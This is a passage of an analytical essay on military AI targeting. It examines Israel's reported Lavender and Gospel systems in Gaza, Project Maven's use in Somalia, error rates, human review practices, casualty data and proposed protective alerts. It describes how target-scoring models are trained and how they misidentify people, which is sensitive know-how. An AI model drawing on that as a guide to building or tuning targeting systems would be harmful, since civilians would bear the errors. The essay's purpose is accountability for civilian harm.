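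Far more public evidence exists about Israel's use of software in Gaza, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, reported that the army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

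According to the officers, developers gave Lavender data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which features those people had in common, then searched for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

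A book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. People familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that these features could raise a person's score, as could being named in Hamas files (Dwoskin, 2024, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*).

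War can make such features weaker evidence of membership. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of militants and 3% of civilians change phones within a few months. A new phone then multiplies the odds of membership by ten. If war raises the shares to 60% and 50%, a new phone multiplies the odds by only 1.2. One of Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza change phones all the time in war. Address changes must have become common too, because in October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. The public accounts don't say whether the army adjusted the scores.

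Accounts of the training method differ. A legal analysis by the Lieber Institute at West Point describes supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes "positive unlabeled learning", based on a 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI. Human Rights Watch believes the system presented was either Lavender or another tool using the same technology.

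In positive-unlabelled learning, the developers have a list of known members but no list of confirmed non-members. Everyone else is unlabelled, and some of them are members whom nobody has identified. A model can learn to estimate how likely a person is to be on the list, and a standard correction then converts this into the probability of membership:

probability of membership = probability of being on the list / share of all members who are on the list

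If a man has a 10% chance of being on the list, the chance that he is a member is 40% if the list contains a quarter of all members, or 20% if it contains half. Developers have to estimate that share, and the correction works only if the listed members are typical of the unlisted ones.

That is doubtful in Gaza. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel did not know who the junior operatives were, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. The list probably contained too many senior members, yet the army used Lavender mainly to look for junior ones. It is not publicly known whether the developers made this correction or dealt with the bias another way.

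The method is widely used, and Human Rights Watch is too harsh in saying it relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". But with no confirmed civilians in the training data, developers can't use that data to measure how often the model marks a civilian. JINSA described a similar gap in Israel's target-finding software, for which the army needed a separate check.

### What the 10% error rate measured

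About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. B. said the system marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the 10% error rate stayed the same, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked.

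The figure is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, so it already reflects the base rate. The sample was also large enough to be informative. If staff checked 300 people, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about three or four percentage points in either direction.

How the people checking the sample defined a correct answer matters more. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted the selection of a rescue worker as correct. The source also said that training on such people made Lavender more likely to select civilians with similar patterns of communication.

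B. said that on days without enough targets, officers also lowered the score required for an attack, because commanders kept demanding more targets. When they widened the definition of an operative, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers as targets. Suppose, for example, that 90% of the first 20,000 people marked are militants, and that the lower score adds 17,000 people, of whom only 60% are militants. The share of militants on the whole list falls to 76%, but an officer who remembers the first check still believes it is 90%.

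Abraham's sources said Lavender mistakenly flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of known militants. This is the clearest report in any of these cases of software misidentifying people because of a similarity it had learned to look for. The sources said Lavender also flagged people who had the same name and nickname as an operative, which is an error in matching records.

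B. said most of the mistakes happened when an operative gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Even a perfect classifier would not prevent these mistakes if the phone's ownership record was out of date, because its score would describe the previous owner.

No account names a person the army killed and shows that a wrong score led to the death. Human Rights Watch says it could not document when or where the army used these tools. If the sources are right, there is good evidence that the system used the similarity cue, but not that the cue caused any particular strike.

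### From a person's score to a family's house

Lavender rated people, but the army often attacked their homes. According to Abraham, surveillance systems automatically linked people to family houses. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted officers when one of them got home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army used a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details.

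A house could therefore become a target without any software comparing the building with earlier targets. For a strike to hit the intended militant, the score, the phone and the location all had to be right:

chance of hitting the intended militant = chance he is a militant × chance he still has the phone × chance he is at home

If each of the three steps were right 90% of the time when the earlier ones were right, all three would be right about 73% of the time. According to Abraham's sources, some strikes hit a house when the intended target was elsewhere, because officers had not checked the target's location in real time.

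Soldiers could use facial recognition to confirm who was in a house, but not whether that person was still a fighter. An intelligence officer told The Washington Post that soldiers compared photographs of people at home with pictures in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active members of the organisation.

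Most of the civilians killed in these strikes were probably not mistaken for militants. Two of Abraham's sources said that during the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Another officer gave the example of a house containing one operative and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses and had marked the wrong man in ten of them, 1,010 civilians would die, 110 in the ten mistaken strikes and 900 alongside a correctly identified militant.

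The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* goes further and argues that more accurate AI will not reduce civilian harm, because military doctrine and practice also cause it. But in the example, perfect classification would have saved 110 people. Lowering the number of civilian deaths the army accepted could have saved far more.

### What the Gospel did for buildings

The Washington Post describes the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) as an umbrella system built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that draw on intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. It produces coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other sites. An analyst is supposed to vet each set of coordinates before a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", the army's list of places it may attack.

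One of its image-recognition algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. This is a similarity cue in the strict sense, because developers trained the algorithm to find a feature of earlier targets. The cue may be reliable if only Hamas used that fabric, but if farmers shaded their crops with something similar, the algorithm could flag their fields too. The Post reports that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes, but it does not give an error rate.

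Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the language-processing software could not distinguish coded conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language tools misinterpreted important slang.

Human Rights Watch says less is known about the Gospel than about Lavender, but thinks the Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning. If so, it might give a building a high score because the building shared features with known Hamas sites, without any confirmed civilian buildings for comparison.

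Aviv Kohavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the Gospel system produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the army announced that the system had helped it strike 12,000 targets. These figures don't measure accuracy, though Brumfiel reports the military's claim that the system has helped reduce civilian casualties.

According to Human Rights Watch, the Gospel's output reportedly included "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacked to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Such an attack may be unlawful, but it is not misidentification if the attackers know the building is civilian.

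Political pressure may also have mattered more than the software. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish summary of the investigation that is openly hostile to Israel, recounts an exchange two days into the war. The army's chief told the cabinet that the army had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000. When told that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings flattened.

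Software could also misjudge whether a building was empty. An intelligence officer told the Post that his unit had to estimate occupancy for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza:

occupancy rate = people estimated from phones in the district / people thought to live there

The system showed green when it estimated that 25% or less of the population remained, which was low enough to send a building to a commander for a decision. Suppose 1,000 people live in a district and half of them stay. If half of those have no working phone, the system counts 250 people and shows green while 500 are still there. The officer pointed out that children have no phones and that batteries run out, and Israel had cut Gaza's power lines. The original population figure may have been unreliable too. Human Rights Watch found Israeli military data online, apparently from a related system, with population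 figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

### Twenty seconds or five hours

How carefully people checked these targets is a main point of dispute. B. told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check would catch some errors but could not protect a civilian man marked by mistake. The strike then needed an assessment of how many civilians it might kill.

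The Washington Post later reported that reviewing a target from Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation when they call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept.

However, the Post also reports that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one at the start of the war. According to the intelligence officer, some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the target only had to be male, which supports B.'s account.

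Both reports could be accurate if practice varied by unit, date and the importance of the target. B. was describing reviews of suspected junior militants, and another of Abraham's sources said a full investigation of such targets was not worth the time. The Post's evidence makes it unlikely that every review took seconds, but it does not rule out that some did.

Staffing roughly limits how long each review could have taken. The Post says about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre around the clock. If each had spent 12 hours a day only reviewing people, they would have needed about 51 days to spend five hours on each of 37,000 people. At three minutes per person, they would have needed about six hours. The army did not necessarily review or attack everyone on the list, but if it got through most of the names within weeks, five-hour reviews can hardly have been typical.

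### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claims in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack.

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) says the Gospel suggests objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation" for an analyst to investigate. It says the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised officer must approve the target before a commander decides whether to attack. Neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the only basis for a target.

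The IDF calls it "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously, but Abraham's main allegation is that people approved the targets with hardly any review. The rule requiring an independent examination answers that allegation only if officers followed it. A written procedure is weak evidence of what they did under pressure in the first weeks, and both news investigations interviewed people who said the checks had become much looser.

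The denial that Israel predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the Israeli officer heading Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and stressed that people make the final decisions. Both statements could be true if the scoring tool is separate from the database called Lavender. In that case, journalists may have the name wrong, but the army would still have software that scores people by their resemblance to known militants.

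*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the Israeli army does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the army gives access to its systems. In September 2026, *netzpolitik.org* interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender violates the law of war (*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*). The analysis can show what follows legally if the reported facts are right, but it can't confirm those facts.

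Army commanders may not have known which targets came from software. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One said he was not sure that the people writing the reports knew which it was. Analysts could open a prediction to see the information behind it, but commanders could not tell from a report that a prediction had been used, so they might not have known to question it.

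The records made after an attack may be no more reliable. According to TRT Haber, the +972 investigation found that the army recorded as a "terrorist" everyone it killed after an algorithm had flagged them. This claim comes from a partisan summary and needs to be confirmed with the army's records. If it is true, a civilian whom Lavender wrongly marked would be counted as a success after his death and could become a false training example, though there is no public evidence that Israel has trained a model on such records. Someone would have to investigate the deaths to correct the records, and the army had reportedly examined only about 150 cases by August 2026.

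## What casualty records show before and after machine identification

Casualty records might show whether a military harms civilians more or less often after it starts using software to identify targets. The comparison needs a baseline from before the software was in use, because people misidentified civilians then too. The main public comparison concerns Project Maven's computer vision in Somalia, which detected objects while people decided whether to attack, so it is evidence about decision support rather than autonomous weapons.

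### How often people made the mistake

The best-known figure for human error comes from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), whose analysis of real incidents found that misidentification caused about half of those in which US and allied forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. In these cases, forces attacked civilians they had mistaken for the target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) explains that the US military had assumed civilians usually died because they were near a valid target.

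CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents from several wars, including those in Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. The "about half" figure covers only Afghanistan, and Lewis and Ilachinski don't give a number of incidents or exact years for it. CNA began this work in Afghanistan in 2009, eight years before the Pentagon started Project Maven, so the figure probably describes mostly people working without such software.

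The figure is for incidents, not deaths. The international force in Afghanistan tracked all types of operation, so that half probably includes drivers shot at checkpoints as well as people killed in air strikes. Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two types. In misperception, civilians seem threatening because of their appearance or behaviour, like a driver who doesn't slow down because dust hides the soldier waving at him. In misassociation, someone attaches correct information about an enemy to the wrong person, vehicle or place.

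Half of harmful incidents is also not an error rate for strikes. If 1,000 strikes harmed civilians 40 times, and 20 of those were misidentifications, the attackers would have misidentified the target in 2% of strikes. To follow the risk over time, CNA used a different measure:

civilian harm rate = strikes that harm civilians / all strikes

This rate can change without new technology. After CNA's first analysis, commanders changed the rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year. Lewis and Ilachinski warn that the rate also depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation.

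### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of US strikes in Somalia. It compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Katrina Manson's book gives that month as the date Maven arrived at an airbase where US special forces were stationed. The counts in this table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article. The last row divides deaths by strikes.

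| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike.

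The rise in the harm rate, from one in seven strikes (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could be chance. With so few strikes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

### How Airwars counted the dead

Airwars built its Somalia database from US military statements, news reports, photos, videos, social media posts and internal military documents, according to The Intercept (2020). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. A death that nobody reported would be missing from the database. If reporters or residents paid more attention to strikes after 2017, the count could rise without any change in the strikes.

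It is also hard to establish who carried out a strike. The 2026 analysis counts "alleged" US strikes, and its two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years. That is more than the minimum for the whole campaign since 2007 in Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which gives a range of 91 to 167 deaths from "declared or likely" US actions. Either the 2026 analysis included strikes with weaker evidence of US involvement, or Airwars has revised its figures. If the share of doubtful strikes differed between the two periods, the comparison would be skewed. An analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, makes a related criticism, that Airwars' counts can mislead people about whether US strikes are increasing if they ignore the caveats.

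The official count of civilian deaths in Somalia is too small to use in place of independent estimates. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), which relays a Guardian investigation, reports that US Africa Command has confirmed six civilian deaths over the years of its operations there. Airwars estimates up to 170.

Neither source separates misidentified civilians from bystanders in these totals. A count of civilian deaths also omits some misidentifications. For example, a US strike in September 2016 killed up to 22 friendly fighters, who would not be counted even if the attackers had mistaken them for the enemy.

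### What else changed in Somalia

The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. A review of 884 US operations in four countries, reported in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes.

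The new rules took effect in March 2017, about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules. Splitting that period in March would be more informative. If the harm rate had already risen between March and December, Maven could not have caused that part of the increase, though nine months might contain too few strikes to tell.

The date Maven came into actual use, December 2017, is also uncertain. Special operations troops there disconnected its first version for a time, and the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes its algorithms aided. Some of the 153 later strikes may therefore have had no help from Maven.

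Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. Suppose the looser rules alone would have raised deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.60. The actual figure was 0.52, so something, possibly the software, would have reduced the harm. Bot Mutiny reports that the Intercept article names the other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases.

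### Alerts that might protect civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski argue that the debate about military AI has focused on whether it endangers civilians and neglected how it could protect them. They think software could make some narrow checks that people miss under pressure, and they suggest starting with four alerts, all of which would support human decisions.

Software could warn operators when people or vehicles enter the area around a target. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, so they may not notice someone approaching from the side. Forces in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire, and software could monitor that view throughout.

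Another alert would compare the images used to estimate civilian harm with newer ones taken for the attack. The estimate might be days or weeks old, and an extra car beside a building could mean that a family has moved in. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, militaries have no standard process or tool to check for such changes.

Software could also detect when a surveillance team has lost its target and started following a different vehicle. These swaps often happen because nobody keeps checking that the vehicle is the same one. The remaining proposal is for software to recognise protected emblems such as the red cross, which are hard to distinguish through an infrared camera.

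Only the alerts for swapped vehicles and emblems deal directly with misidentification. The other two mainly protect civilians near a real target, although comparing images might also show that a site has changed use. Lewis and Ilachinski anticipated that problem four years before the Minab strike. Their examples of remaining risk include out-of-date targeting data and a warehouse that has become a religious centre. A team could not learn from any of the four alerts whether the containers going into a car held water or explosives.

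Australia's armed forces have tested emblem recognition in field experiments, which Lewis and Ilachinski say showed that it was useful. They present the other three alerts as proposals, and none of the works named above reports how any of the four performed in combat. Lewis and Ilachinski also reviewed the 2021 Kabul strike and concluded that such tools might have helped to avert it, but they already knew what had gone wrong.

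False alarms from a protective alert are less dangerous than those from software that proposes targets. Suppose civilians enter the area in 30 of 1,000 planned strikes, and an alert catches 80% of those cases but goes off in 10% of the others. It would give 24 correct warnings and 97 false ones. A false warning might only delay a strike by a minute, whereas a false target could lead to someone's death. The delay matters more if the target is about to escape or attack, and operators may start to ignore an alert that is wrong four times out of five. They may also take silence as proof that the area is clear, even though the alert misses six of the 30 cases.

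Lewis and Ilachinski doubt that militaries will pursue these tools. They observed no military trying to field equipment to protect civilians. Militaries often cite precision weapons as protection, but Lewis and Ilachinski point out that even these were bought to hit targets more effectively. Precision also does not protect civilians who are mistaken for the target.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology in its Maven product is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no casualty data to support the claim.

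### Fewer errors per strike, more errors in total

Software that finds targets faster can increase the total number of mistakes even if it makes each mistake less likely:

mistaken strikes = number of strikes × share of strikes that are mistaken

Suppose a military carries out 100 strikes and misidentifies the target in ten of them, or 10%. It then adopts software that halves the error rate to 5% and uses it to carry out 1,000 strikes. The number of mistaken strikes rises to 50. The error rate would have to fall to 1% to keep that number at ten.

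Strikes on correctly identified targets also harm civilians. If one in ten does, the slower campaign harms civilians in nine such strikes and the faster one in 95. Including mistaken strikes, the number that harm civilians rises from 19 in the slower campaign to 145 in the faster one.

Strikes in Somalia rose from 64 to 153, and the share that harmed civilians also rose, from about one in seven. Whatever caused the increase in strikes, that share would have had to fall to about one in 17 to keep the number of harmful strikes the same.

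The error rate may also rise above 5% if a military finds the extra targets by accepting weaker evidence, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender.

But more strikes don't always increase total harm. They could replace artillery fire or a ground assault that would have killed more people, or they could shorten a war. Commanders could also use the software to check the original 100 targets more carefully, which in the example would reduce the mistaken strikes from ten to five. Commanders decide how many strikes to carry out, so any prediction of total harm depends partly on how they will use the time the software saves.

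### The records an answer would need

To find out whether software changes the rate of misidentification, investigators would need a record of each strike that shows what role, if any, the software played in the outcome.

| Record | What it would allow investigators to do |
|---|---|
| Each program that handled the target, with its version | Compare strikes with and without the software |
| The program's output, including any label, score and time | Tell a wrong label from a correct detection that people misread |
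| What the reviewer checked and decided | See whether a person added evidence or only approved |
| The rules in force and the type of operation | Compare strikes made under similar conditions |
| A later finding on what the target really was | Separate misidentified civilians from bystanders |

Investigators would also need records of strikes that harmed nobody, so that they could calculate what share of strikes harmed people. They would need records of the targets that reviewers rejected to tell how many of the software's errors people caught.

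The international force in Afghanistan kept a spreadsheet of civilian harm that listed the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. Adding a column for software would have been simple, but filling it in would have required keeping track of which software contributed to each target. The US military says it could not do this for at least one strike in Iraq.

In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for its strikes in Somalia, DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). A report required by Congress led the Pentagon to accept that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*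 (2026), objects that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not help. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike targets, so Maven would fall outside it. States at a UN conference were deciding in November 2026 whether to start negotiating such a treaty.

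Even with complete records, investigators would need about 430 strikes with the software and 430 without it to detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%. This assumes the usual statistical standards of an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The Somalia analysis had 217 strikes in total. The United States carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran, but Maven supported almost all of them, leaving hardly any for comparison. A military could avoid this problem by giving new software to some units a few months before others and recording the results for both groups.
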